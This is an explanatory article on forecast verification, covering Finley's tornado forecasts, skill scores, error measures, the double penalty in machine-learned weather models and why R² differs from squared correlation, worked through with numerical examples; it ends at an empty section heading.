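# Skill scores and R² for comparing a forecast with a baseline: definitions, interpretation and pitfalls

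## What is being compared when a forecast is scored

Forecast scoring, which meteorologists call forecast verification, means comparing forecasts with what later happened and expressing the result as a number. Some scores measure the size of the errors, and others measure how closely forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together. A skill score measures how much better a forecast does than a simple forecast called the *baseline*, such as the long-run average or the latest observed value. R², familiar from regression, is a skill score whose baseline is the mean of the outcomes. The same measures apply to any numerical forecast, such as one of temperature, inflation or hospital admissions, and with some changes to forecasts of yes-or-no events.

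These measures often disagree about which of two forecasts is better. The disagreement is as old as the subject, and it began with tornadoes.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

In July 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. Twice a day from March to May he had classed conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States as favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. He then reported the percentage of forecasts that proved correct. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the three months into one table:

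| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 occasions out of 2,803, or 96.6%. But a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%, making 51 mistakes to Finley's 95.

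Critics noticed this almost at once. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, quotes a letter that *Science* printed a month after Finley's paper, signed only "G": "An ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. The writer argued that an expert should get credit only for doing better than the ignoramus, and only by the amount of the difference. In September the geologist G. K. Gilbert (possibly the same "G", though this is unproven) worked out the 98.2% figure and proposed a replacement for percentage correct.

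Gilbert's complaint was that Finley had treated "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally hard calls. His replacement leaves out the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado and subtracts the hits that luck alone would supply. Someone who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random over 2,803 occasions, 51 of which had tornadoes, could expect 100 × 51 / 2,803 ≈ 1.8 hits. Gilbert took 1.8 away from Finley's 28 hits, and also from the 123 occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed:

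(28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) = 0.216

In November the philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some share of the forecasts and a random guesser the rest, and he solved for the infallible share. It equals the fraction of tornadoes that Finley forecast minus the fraction of tornado-free occasions on which he forecast a tornado: 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523. In December the mathematician M. H. Doolittle presented another measure, which multiplies Peirce's difference by the difference between the frequency of tornadoes after a "tornado" forecast and their frequency after a "no tornado" forecast: 0.523 × (28/100 − 23/2,703) = 0.142. Murphy points out that this measure, presented years before statisticians had a general theory of correlation, is the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes.

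By the end of the year, the same 2,803 forecasts had received scores of 0.966, 0.216, 0.523 and 0.142, all calculated correctly. Doolittle added a fifth in 1888 by correcting percentage correct for chance. Someone who forecast 100 tornadoes at random would be right about 94.7% of the time, and Finley's 96.6% closes 0.355 of the gap between that and 100%. On the same measure and the same data, Finley beats the random guesser but loses to a constant forecast of "no tornado". Doolittle himself saw no use for the figure, writing that taking chance out of such percentages "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

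Finley's forecasts did carry information about tornadoes. A tornado occurred on 28% of the occasions when he forecast one and on fewer than 1% of the occasions when he did not. The constant forecast carries no such information and would never have warned anyone. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes the *quality* of forecasts, meaning their correspondence with outcomes, from their *value*, meaning the benefit to people who act on them. Skill scores measure quality, so a forecast that scores higher can still be worthless to its users.

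### Pairs, and a baseline

All of these measures are computed from a list of pairs, each containing a forecast and the outcome it referred to. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, built a general theory on the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, which records how often each combination occurs. For Finley's forecasts, the four counts in the table give this distribution.

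For numerical forecasts, the table of the joint distribution becomes very large. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, studied 590 forecasts of the daily high temperature in Oklahoma City. The forecast and observed day-to-day changes spanned 73 whole-degree Fahrenheit values, which allows 73 × 73 = 5,329 combinations, far more than 590 days could fill. A score reduces the joint distribution to one number, and two scores can disagree because they discard different information. The joint distribution itself omits the order of the forecast-outcome pairs, which matters when the baseline is the previous outcome.

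Scoring a forecast also requires deciding what counts as the outcome. Finley forecast whether conditions would favour tornadoes, but he scored his forecasts by whether a funnel cloud appeared inside the district during the forecast period. His reports came from about 800 stations spread over a vast area. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out in *Forecast Verification* that observers could easily have missed a tornado far from any station, and that Finley was therefore really forecasting funnel clouds within sight of an observer. Some of his 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported.

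The baseline, which meteorologists call the reference forecast, supplies a second forecast for every outcome, and the same score applies to both. Jolliffe and Stephenson describe three common baselines. The first is a random forecast, as in Gilbert's correction. The second is the *average baseline* (climatology, to meteorologists), which always forecasts the long-run average of past outcomes. The third is the *last-value baseline* (persistence), which forecasts that the next outcome will equal the latest one. It is often hard to beat over short periods.

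### Mean, variance, and in-sample scores

Suppose five outcomes are, in order, 14, 18, 12, 16 and 10. Their *mean* is their sum divided by their number, 70/5 = 14. Their *variance* is the average squared difference from the mean. The differences are 0, 4, −2, 2 and −4, and their squares are 0, 16, 4, 4 and 16, so the variance is 40/5 = 8. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, here about 2.83, and is in the same units as the outcomes. Many textbooks divide by one less than the number of values, which would give a variance of 10, to correct a bias in estimating the variance of a larger population from a sample. The divisor here is the full number of values because this makes the relations between scores hold exactly.

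A score also depends on whether the forecast was built using the outcomes it is scored against. If it was, the score is *in-sample*, as when an analyst fits an equation to data and scores it on the same data. Otherwise, the score is *out-of-sample*. In-sample scores overstate the forecast's skill, because a method with enough adjustable parameters can fit chance patterns in the data used to build it. Meteorologists call the excess *artificial skill*.

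The cleanest way to test a forecasting method is to score it on events that have not happened yet. For long-range forecasts this can take years, so analysts usually split the data they have into a training set, on which they build the method, and a test set, on which they score it. In cross-validation, they rotate the split so that each part of the data serves as the test set in turn. Jolliffe and Stephenson caution that the outcomes in a test set already existed when the analyst chose the method, and knowing them may have influenced the choice.

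Baselines raise the same problem. A baseline that always forecasts 14, the mean of the five outcomes above, uses information nobody had until the fifth outcome was known. The meteorologist H. H. Clayton made this objection to Gilbert's measure in 1889, arguing that the frequency of an event should come from earlier records, not from the period under test. Murphy agrees, and adds that using the frequency from the test period understates skill because forecasters get no credit for recognising that the period would be unusual.

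### Five properties of a forecast

Writers on verification distinguish nine or ten attributes of forecast quality. Five are enough for comparing a forecast with a baseline, and most confusion about skill scores comes from mistaking one of the five for another.

*Overall bias* is the mean forecast minus the mean outcome. Finley forecast tornadoes about twice as often as they occurred (on 3.6% of occasions, compared with 1.8%). A forecast with zero bias can still be poor, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In an example from Brooks and Doswell, a forecaster who is 20 degrees too warm on five days and 20 degrees too cold on five others has the same bias as one who is right on all ten.

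*Association* is the tendency of forecasts and outcomes to move together. Murphy describes how the climatologist Wladimir Köppen tested for it by checking whether opposite forecasts preceded different weather. In Hamburg in the summer of 1883, warm weather followed 17% of the "warm" forecasts issued a month ahead and 14% of the "cold" ones, so those forecasts had almost no association with the weather. For forecasts issued daily, the figures were 77% and 0%. Association does not take level or scale into account, so forecasts that are exactly ten degrees too high every day are still perfectly associated with the outcomes.

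*Accuracy* is the closeness of individual forecasts to their outcomes, and is usually measured by averaging the errors after removing their signs. The Oklahoma City data show that a forecast can have little bias and still be inaccurate. Using yesterday's high temperature as today's forecast gave a bias of 0.15°F, because errors in the two directions nearly cancelled over two years, but the typical error was 6.62°F. The National Weather Service forecasters had a larger bias, 0.49°F, but were more accurate, with a typical error of 2.80°F.

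*Calibration*, or reliability, is the agreement between a forecast value and the average outcome over all the occasions when that value was forecast. One of the computer-based forecasts for Oklahoma City had a calibration fault. On more than half the days for which it predicted a cooling of about 5°F, the temperature hardly changed. A forecast can have no overall bias and still be badly calibrated if it is too high at one end of its range and too low at the other.

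*Skill* is accuracy relative to a baseline. *Forecast verification*, a guide from the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research (JWGFVR), explains why it is useful: forecasts may be accurate merely because the weather was easy to forecast. A temperature forecaster in a place with steady weather can have no skill despite making smaller errors than a skilled forecaster somewhere stormier. In 1884, Gilbert was already crediting hits beyond chance to the forecaster's "skill in inference". Skill is the only one of the five properties that changes when the baseline changes but the pairs stay the same.

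### Three forecasts of the same outcomes

Here are the five outcomes again, with three forecasts of them. The numbers could be temperatures, or sales in thousands.

| Occasion | Outcome | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 13 | 20 | 16 |
| 2 | 18 | 17 | 28 | 20 |
| 3 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 24 | 18 |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Mean | 14 | 14 | 20 | 17 |
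| Variance | 8 | 3.2 | 32 | 3.2 |

Forecast A is never more than 2 away from the outcome, and its errors cancel, so it has no overall bias. It varies less than the outcomes, with a variance of 3.2 against their 8. Its highest value is below the highest outcome, and its lowest is above the lowest outcome. It is perfectly calibrated at 13, the only value it uses twice, because the outcomes were 14 and 12, which average 13.

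Forecast B always equals twice the outcome minus 8, so its association with the outcomes is perfect. Anyone who knew the rule could add 8, halve the result and recover each outcome exactly. As issued, however, B is too high on all five occasions, by as much as 10, and its swings are twice as wide as those of the outcomes. A constant forecast of 14 would have been closer than B on every occasion but the last.

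Forecast C is A plus 3, so it rises and falls exactly as A does and contains the same information, but it has an overall bias of 3.

The best forecast depends on whether the user can correct it. A looks like the obvious choice for someone who has to use the numbers as they arrive. B looks better than A for someone who can correct them first, provided that the rule behind it continues to hold for new outcomes, and five in-sample pairs are weak evidence for that. The choice between B and C is less clear. C is closer than B to the outcome on the first, second and fourth occasions and ties with it on the third, but a straight-line correction can make B exact, which is not possible for C.

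## Average error: MAE, MSE and RMSE

The error of a forecast f for an outcome y is f − y, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. The average of the errors, called the mean error, is the overall bias. The *mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average of the errors with their signs removed. The *mean squared error* (MSE) is the average of the squared errors. Its square root, the *root mean squared error* (RMSE), is in the same units as the outcomes.

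Forecast A's errors on the five occasions are −1, −1, 1, −1 and 2. They sum to zero, so the mean error is 0. The MAE is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2)/5 = 1.2, the MSE is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4)/5 = 1.6, and the RMSE is √1.6 ≈ 1.26. The same arithmetic for B, for C and for a constant forecast of 14 gives:

| Forecast | Mean error | MAE | MSE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.26 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 44 | 6.63 |
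| C | 3 | 3 | 10.6 | 3.26 |
| Always 14 | 0 | 2.4 | 8 | 2.83 |

B comes last on every measure despite its perfect association with the outcomes, and C also does worse than the constant forecast. The constant, 14, is the mean of the outcomes, so its MSE equals their variance, 8.

MSE and RMSE rank forecasts of the same outcomes in the same order, but MAE can rank them differently. A forecaster who is wrong by 2 on all five occasions has an MAE of 2 and an MSE of 4. One who is right four times and wrong by 6 once has a lower MAE, 1.2, but a higher MSE, 7.2. RMSE is never smaller than MAE, and the two are equal only when all the errors are the same size.

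### Bias and scatter

Forecast C is A plus 3, and its MSE is higher than A's by exactly 9, the square of 3. To see why, write each error as the mean error plus a deviation from it. Its square then has three parts: the squared mean error, twice the mean error times the deviation, and the squared deviation. The deviations average zero, so the middle part vanishes from the average, leaving

MSE = (mean error)² + variance of the errors

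For A this is 0 + 1.6, for B it is 36 + 8, and for C it is 9 + 1.6. Subtracting 3 from every C forecast lowers its MSE to 1.6, the same as A's. Subtracting 6 from every B forecast lowers its MSE only to 8, no better than always forecasting 14, because B's swings are still twice as wide as the observed ones. (A later section splits the variance of the errors further.) MAE has no such identity. Adding 3 to every A forecast raises its MAE by 1.8, an amount that depends on how many of A's errors were negative and how large they were.

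### The mean and the median as targets

Suppose a repair will take 1, 2 or 9 days, each equally likely, and the customer wants a single number. The mean of the three possibilities is 4 and the median, the middle one, is 2. Which is the better forecast depends on the measure:

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days (median) | 2.67 | 16.67 |
| 4 days (mean) | 3.33 | 12.67 |

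The result for squared error follows from the identity above. For any forecast x, the expected squared error is (x − mean)² plus the variance of the possible outcomes. The variance doesn't depend on x, so the best x is the mean.

Raising a forecast by a small step increases the absolute error by that step for every outcome below the forecast and reduces it by the same step for every outcome above it. The expected absolute error therefore falls when the forecast moves toward the side with more than half the probability, and it is smallest at the median.

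When the possible outcomes are spread symmetrically, the mean and median are equal and the choice makes no difference, but it can matter a lot when outcomes are skewed. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and scored three imaginary forecasters. The statistician knows the process that generates the prices and forecasts the true mean for each day. The optimist forecasts 5 every day, and the pessimist forecasts 0.05.

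| Forecaster | MSE | MAE | Mean error relative to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

The pessimist, who ignores the market, narrowly beats the statistician on MAE, and the optimist wins when each absolute error is divided by the forecast. The statistician has the best information, but she forecasts the mean, and the median is what minimizes expected absolute error. The prices are so skewed that each day's median is only 0.455 times its mean. If she had known that MAE would decide the contest, she could have forecast the medians and achieved an MAE of 0.86.

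Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a point forecast (a single number) should either announce the score in advance or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or the median. If they name a quantity, they should use a score that this quantity minimises in expectation, which statisticians call a *consistent* score for that quantity. Kolassa (2020), in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, took the stricter view that judging one set of point forecasts by several measures makes no sense. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, found that no single set of solar power forecasts was best on both MAE and RMSE. They allow extra measures for insight, but want forecasts to be judged mainly on the measure they were made for.

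The 1988 paper *Forecasting and loss functions* argued against matching, saying that it is impractical because one forecast has many uses, and that there was little evidence it would change which methods ranked best. The first point still holds for a public weather forecast. The second depends on how skewed the outcomes are. Gneiting's simulation shows that the ranking can change, but the outcomes in it were unusually skewed.

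The forecast's use sometimes determines whether it should target the mean or the median. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2023), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for actuaries, work with 82,017 claims for workplace injuries whose mean cost is far above the median. An insurer setting prices needs the means, because they add up to the expected cost of the whole portfolio. The sum of the medians generally differs from the median of the total. The *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* (2022) gives the example of two independent quantities, each from a skewed distribution with a mean of 2 and a median of about 1.68. Their total has a mean of 4 but a median of 3.67, while the two medians add up to 3.36. In the same example, minimising the expected percentage error, a popular measure in business, requires a forecast of 0.69 for each quantity, about a third of its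 mean.

### What an average error leaves out

You need a baseline to judge whether a forecast with an RMSE of 1.26 was any good, because the outcomes may have been easy to forecast.

Average errors also depend on units, which causes problems when they are averaged over different quantities. Suppose one method is off by 1 on a small product line and by 100 on a large one, while another is off by 5 and 99. Their average squared errors are 5,000.5 and 4,913. The second method scores better because its error on the large product line is 1% smaller, even though its error on the small one is five times as large.

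This happened in the M-competition, a contest in the early 1980s that tested forecasting methods on 1,001 time series. Zellner claimed in 1986 that a Bayesian method was the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. Chatfield re-examined the data and found that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE ranking, as recounted in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992). In a commentary printed with Armstrong and Collopy's reply, *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures* (1992), Chatfield recommended disregarding the competition's MSE results. His test for a sound comparison across series is whether the overall result stays the same when one series is converted from dollars to pounds.

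Percentage errors pass that test but become very large when an outcome is close to zero. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) reports that papers at leading AI conferences regularly use them on plainly unsuitable data. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing the errors by the MAE of the last-value baseline, which gives a measure close to a skill score.

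Even within one series, a single case can dominate the RMSE. If 99 errors have size 1 and one has size 30, the MAE is 1.29 but the RMSE is 3.16, and the large error supplies 90% of the MSE. Whether this is a fault depends on the use. An electricity grid may cope with a hundred small errors but fail on one large one, so giving large errors extra weight is useful there. Stephen Taylor, a finance researcher writing in the same set of commentaries, thought it dubious to discard extreme cases when forecasting market prices, because dramatic price changes are real and have practical consequences. Still, it helps to check how few cases produced a difference in RMSE before calling one forecast better.

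### Why squared error favours smooth forecasts

Suppose a storm will bring 10 mm of rain to one of ten towns in a row, and the forecaster knows it will hit either the fourth or the fifth, with equal probability. If she forecasts 10 mm for the fourth town and the rain falls on the fifth, she has an error of 10 at each, and the MSE over the ten towns is 200/10 = 20. If she had forecast no rain anywhere, she would have had one error of 10 and an MSE of 10, even though that forecast gives no warning of the storm. Meteorologists call this counting of a misplaced storm as two errors the *double penalty*.

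Forecasting 5 mm for both towns gives an MSE of 5 wherever the storm goes. The sharp forecast gives an MSE of 0 half the time and 20 the other half, an average of 10. The blurred forecast therefore has the best expected score, although it describes two half-strength storms, which cannot happen. This follows from the earlier result about means, since 5 mm is the mean of the possibilities in each town.

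Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a short general proof. Let the outcomes have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the forecasts have mean 0, standard deviation s and correlation ρ with the outcomes (a measure of association that is 1 at its highest). The expected squared error is then

s² + 1 − 2sρ

and it is lowest when s = ρ. If the correlation is 0.6, forecasts that vary as much as the weather does have an MSE of 0.80, and forecasts with only 60% of that variation have an MSE of 0.64. The less predictable something is, the more a forecaster gains by flattening it.

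Misplacing a weather system causes more squared error when the system is small, because a given shift is larger relative to its size. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) models a weather feature as a wave and calculates the squared error from misplacing it by 50 km. For a wave about 200 km long, the size of a thunderstorm complex, the paper reports an error 1,600 times that of an equally strong wave about 8,000 km long. That figure uses an approximation for small shifts, and the paper's exact formula gives about 1,300.

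The double penalty also shapes the forecasts of machine-learning models trained to reduce squared error. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, was trained this way on decades of past weather and learned to blur its forecasts. Subich and colleagues found that its five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the natural variability at wavelengths of about 1,250 km, and more at shorter ones. They then briefly retrained the model with a modified error measure that scores the strength of weather patterns at each scale separately from how well their positions match. They estimated that the finest scale the model represented realistically fell to about 160 km. The two figures use different criteria, because the retrained model had too much variation at small scales rather than too little. Five days before Hurricane Ian in 2022, both versions placed the storm within about 125 km of its true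 position, but the original made it far too weak.

### Comparing machine-learned and physical weather models

A conventional weather model solves the equations of atmospheric physics and isn't tuned to minimise one particular score. Each run produces a possible state of the atmosphere, with storms at full strength. GraphCast's forecasts are closer to an average over possible states, which smooths out storms. This gives GraphCast an advantage when models are compared on RMSE, so a lower RMSE could reflect better information about the weather, better-judged smoothing, or both.

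Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, try to separate the two. They take all of a model's forecasts of one variable at one place, a fixed number of days ahead, and replace each number with a probability distribution. They choose the distributions that best fit the actual outcomes, provided that a higher forecast never gets a lower distribution. They score the result with the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which extends absolute error to probability forecasts. The CRPS is the expected distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast distribution, minus half the expected distance between two such draws (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). If the forecast puts all its probability on one number, the CRPS equals the absolute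 error.

Only the order of the original forecasts affects this *potential CRPS*, so shrinking a model's swings doesn't change its score. Forecasts A and C would score the same, and B would get a perfect 0, because each B forecast corresponds to exactly one outcome and higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues tested the idea on 10,000 simulated cases with skewed outcomes. Forecasting the mean gave the lower RMSE (7.58 against 7.75), and forecasting the median gave the lower MAE (5.00 against 5.09). Both had a potential CRPS of 3.52 because they contained the same information.

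The test on real data used 2020 forecasts from the WeatherBench 2 archive. It compared GraphCast, Huawei's machine-learned Pangu-Weather, and HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The forecasts were made twice a day and covered air pressure, temperature and wind near the surface, one to ten days ahead, at 29,040 points around the globe. When all three models started from the same series of weather estimates and were scored against that series, GraphCast did best for every variable at every range. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES on pressure and wind but did worse on temperature.

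Blurring alone therefore does not explain GraphCast's lead. The ranking can still depend on which estimate of the weather is used as the truth, as it did for temperature when the machine-learned models started from a different estimate. The method also tests one variable at one place at a time, so it does not penalize a map that is physically impossible as a whole. And because the fit uses the same outcomes it is scored on, the result measures how good a model's forecasts could be after ideal correction, which may be better than the forecasts as issued. Gneiting and colleagues consider it better in principle to announce the score in advance, and offer their measure for cases where doing so would put the competitors on an unequal footing.

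The dispute has since moved to extreme weather, where blurring should do the most harm. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that HRES beats the machine-learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. They scored the models only on occasions when a record was broken. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, object that this selection favours any model that often forecasts records, because the sample excludes its false alarms. They kept every occasion and used a version of the potential CRPS that counts only the probabilities above a high threshold or below a low one. GraphCast then beat HRES for every variable, every type of monthly record and every forecast range.

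In parallel work on forecasts for 2022, the same group compared one set of models using three scores. HRES scored best when only record-breaking occasions counted. It was also best at short range on the potential CRPS, but not consistently best overall. It was worst at longer range on a squared error weighted towards extremes. The machine-learned models forecast records less often, so most of their weighted error came from missed records, while most of HRES's came from false alarms.

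None of this helps someone reading a machine-learned forecast that, as issued, shows no record. The correction behind the potential CRPS cannot help with future records either, because when Biegert and colleagues fit it to past data alone, it gives zero probability to values outside those data. Issuing forecasts as probabilities from the start avoids part of the difficulty, because machine-learned and physical models then produce the same kind of forecast. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) compares two such machine-learned systems, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's ensemble of physical model runs, both raw and statistically corrected, and finds that the machine-learned systems predict record heat over land better.

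## Correlation, squared correlation and R²

Forecast B ranks last on average error, although it rises and falls in perfect step with the outcomes. It ranks first on the *Pearson correlation*, r, because r measures only association. R² compares the size of the errors with how much the outcomes vary. People often confuse R² with the square of r. The two are equal for a straight line fitted to data by least squares, which is where most people first meet them, but they can differ greatly for forecasts of new outcomes.

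### Computing r

To compute r, subtract the mean from each forecast and from each outcome, multiply the two differences for each occasion, and average the products. This average is the *covariance*. It is positive when the forecasts tend to be above their mean on the same occasions as the outcomes are above theirs. For Forecast A, both means are 14:

| Occasion | Outcome − 14 | Forecast A − 14 | Product |
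|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | −2 | 8 |

The covariance is 24/5 = 4.8. Dividing it by the two standard deviations removes the units:

r = 4.8 / (√3.2 × √8) = 4.8 / 5.06 = 0.949

so r² = 0.90. For B the covariance is 16, and the standard deviations √32 and √8 also multiply to 16, so r = 1. C's differences from its own mean are the same as A's, which gives it the same r² of 0.90.

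The value of r lies between −1 and 1. Suppose we rescale the forecasts and outcomes to have mean 0 and variance 1, by subtracting each series' mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The average squared gap between the two rescaled series is then 2 − 2r. This can't be negative, so r can't exceed 1. Similarly, the average squared sum is 2 + 2r, so r can't be less than −1. In effect, r measures squared error after rescaling has given the forecasts the same mean and spread as the outcomes.

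The same rescaling hides two kinds of error. Suppose someone replaces every forecast f with a + bf, where b is positive. The mean forecast becomes a plus b times the old mean, so a cancels when the mean is subtracted, and each difference from the mean is b times as large as before. The covariance and the forecasts' standard deviation both grow by the factor b, which cancels when one is divided by the other:

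r(a + bf, y) = b × cov(f, y) / (b × SD(f) × SD(y)) = r(f, y)

C is A with a = 3 and b = 1, and B is the outcomes with a = −8 and b = 2. If b is negative, the covariance changes sign but the standard deviation does not, so r changes sign and r² stays the same. A model whose output is a nonzero multiple of the observed values plus a constant therefore has a squared correlation of 1, however far its output is from the observations. Legates and McCabe (1999) warned hydrologists about this in *Evaluating the use of "goodness-of-fit" measures in hydrologic and hydroclimatic model validation*.

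Squaring a correlation removes its sign, so r² can be high even when predictions run in the opposite direction to the outcomes. This happened in one case in *ODP-Bench* (2025), which tests methods of predicting how accurate an image classifier will be on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. The predicted scores ran in the opposite direction to the true accuracies, but r² was still very high.

### R² and its negative values

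R² is one minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the outcomes' squared deviations from their mean. Dividing both sums by the number of occasions gives

R² = 1 − MSE / (variance of the outcomes)

The outcomes in the example have a variance of 8, so for A this is 1 − 1.6/8 = 0.80.

| Forecast | MSE | r² | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 44 | 1 | −4.5 |
| C | 10.6 | 0.90 | −0.325 |
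| Always 14 | 8 | undefined | 0 |

R² is a skill score whose baseline is the mean of the outcomes. A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, always forecasting that mean gives 0, and there is no lower limit. For a fixed set of outcomes, R² ranks forecasts in the same order as MSE because the variance of the outcomes is fixed. The correlation between a constant forecast and the outcomes is undefined because the forecast's standard deviation is zero.

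R² can be negative, even though it is written as a square. According to the documentation of *r2_score*, the R² function in the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, it "need not actually be the square of a quantity R". One example there has outcomes of 1, 2 and 3 and forecasts of 3, 2 and 1. The forecasts run in exactly the opposite direction to the outcomes, so R² is −3, while r² is 1. The function also depends on the order of its two inputs. Swapping Forecast A and the outcomes gives 1 − 1.6/3.2 = 0.50 instead of 0.80, but doesn't change r.

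Li (2017), in *Assessing the accuracy of predictive models for numerical data*, used simulations to show how much correlation and R² can differ. He made every forecast an exact multiple of the outcome and varied the multiple, which he called the slope. He then repeated the simulations with forecasts that shrank towards the outcomes' mean instead of zero. He expressed R² as a percentage and called it "variance explained".

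| Slope | r | Variance explained, shrinking towards zero | Variance explained, shrinking towards the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 95.8% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 32.7% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 1 | −106.1% | 51% |

The last column can be calculated from b, the size of the forecasts' swings around the mean as a fraction of the outcomes' swings. Each error is (1 − b) times the outcome's distance from the mean, so R² = 1 − (1 − b)², which is 0.84 when b = 0.6. Multiplying by 0.6 without restoring the mean also makes the forecasts too low on average, which lowers R² more the farther the outcomes lie from zero. Li's figures imply a mean about 1.8 standard deviations above zero, so most of the fall to −106% comes from this bias.

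Li also ran versions with random noise in the forecasts, where r can rise even as the forecasts become less accurate. When he raised the slope from 1 to 1.2, variance explained fell from 92.5% to 75.2%, but r rose from 0.970 to 0.979 because the forecasts' swings grew while the noise stayed the same size.

He concludes that r and r² are incorrect as measures of accuracy. That is right, and the algebra would have shown it without a simulation. But r does measure association, which is useful to know when someone can still correct the forecast. In *The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance*, Murphy (1995) takes the milder position that neither coefficient is enough on its own for firm conclusions about how well a forecast performs.

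Negative values of R² occur in practice as well as in simulations. Li reports that variance explained ranged from −153% to 97% across 296 published applications of predictive models, and criticizes many studies for recommending models that did worse than the mean.

### Why R² equals r² for a fitted line

Suppose an analyst forecasts each outcome y from a predictor x with a straight line, f = a + bx. Least squares means choosing a and b to minimize the MSE on the available data. The errors e = f − y on those data must then have two properties.

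The first is that the errors average zero. If they didn't, subtracting the mean error from a would lower the MSE by the square of that mean error.

The second is that they have zero covariance with the forecasts. To see this, stretch the forecasts slightly around their mean by adding t(f − mean f) to each, where t is a small number. The result is still a straight line in x, and the MSE changes by

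2t × cov(e, f) + t² × var(f)

If the covariance were nonzero, a small enough t of the opposite sign would make this change negative, so the original line would not have had the lowest MSE.

Now write each outcome as y = f − e. Because cov(e, f) = 0,

cov(f, y) = var(f) − cov(f, e) = var(f)

var(y) = var(f) + var(e) = var(f) + MSE

where the last step uses the zero mean error. Substituting these into the two definitions gives

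R² = 1 − MSE / var(y) = var(f) / var(y)

r² = cov(f, y)² / (var(f) × var(y)) = var(f) / var(y)

So R² equals the squared correlation, provided the line isn't flat (the correlation is undefined for a flat line). The same proof works with several predictors, as long as the equation has an intercept.

A numerical check can use forecast A as the predictor. The least-squares line through the five pairs is −7 + 1.5 × A, which gives fitted values of 12.5, 18.5, 12.5, 15.5 and 11. The errors are −1.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 1, which sum to zero, and the MSE is 0.8. R² is therefore 1 − 0.8/8 = 0.90, the same as A's r².

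R² can never exceed r², because using A unchanged is the same as choosing the line with a = 0 and b = 1, which cannot fit better than the best line.

### Why the equality fails on new data

The errors had both properties because a and b were chosen to fit one particular set of outcomes, and the properties need not hold on another set. Suppose that on three later occasions A forecasts 13, 15 and 17. The fitted line turns these into 12.5, 15.5 and 18.5, and the outcomes are 14, 13 and 18. The errors are −1.5, 2.5 and 0.5. They now average 0.5, and their covariance with the forecasts is 2. On these occasions r² is 0.57 but R² is only 0.375.

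Tipton (2026) points out in *Designing for Prediction* that the equality between R² and squared correlation restates the conditions for a least-squares fit and is not a general property of the two measures. In her example, the task is to predict how sociable 620 people rated themselves from behaviour logged by their smartphones. She cross-validated a least-squares equation based on 100 of the phone measures, leaving out one person at a time. The predictions correlated 0.24 with the actual scores, but R² was −0.171 because the predictions, though in a sensible order, were spread far too widely.

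Tipton then used ridge regression, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. The correlation rose only to 0.28, but r² and R² were now both 0.079. With 600 measures and no shrinkage, R² was −155. With all 1,821 measures, least squares could exactly reproduce the scores it was fitted to, giving an in-sample R² of 1.00, but an earlier analysis that Tipton cites found that it predicted new people's scores far worse than the mean did.

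Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R2*, note that in-sample R² lies between 0 and 1, while out-of-sample R² can be anywhere from 1 down to minus infinity. An estimate of out-of-sample R² from a limited test set also has a standard error, which most reports leave out.

### Competing definitions and labels

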